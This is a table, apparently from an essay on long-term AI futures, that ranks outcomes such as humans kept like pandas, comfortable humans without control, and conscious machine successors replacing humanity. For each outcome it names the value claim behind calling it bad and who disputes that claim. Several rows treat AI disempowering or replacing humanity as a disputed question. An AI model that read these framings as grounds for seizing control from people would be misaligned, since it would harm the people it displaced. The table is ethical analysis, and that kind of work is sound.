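| Miserable tyranny | Endless misery is far worse than a free and fairly happy future | The rulers and people who share their cause | Agreed |
| Humans kept like pandas | Good lives on a sliver of the universe are only a small part of what was possible | People with easygoing values | Disputed, and dependent on what the AI does with the rest |
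| Comfortable humans without control | Self-government is worth more than nearly everything else in a good future | People who judge by how well everyone lives | Disputed |
| Rich machines that feel nothing | Nothing has value unless someone experiences it | Ethical behaviourists and people who value complexity or knowledge for its own sake | Widely agreed as described, but whether real machines fit the description depends on whether they are conscious |
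| Flourishing conscious successors | The continuation of humanity matters, however good the lives that replace it | Successionists and many people who judge impartially by welfare | Disputed if the transition is peaceful; nearly everyone condemns it if the machines kill people |
| One group's ideal for everyone | The winners' ideal is worth little compared with what others hoped for | The winners | Disputed, though people may agree to prevent it while nobody knows who would win |
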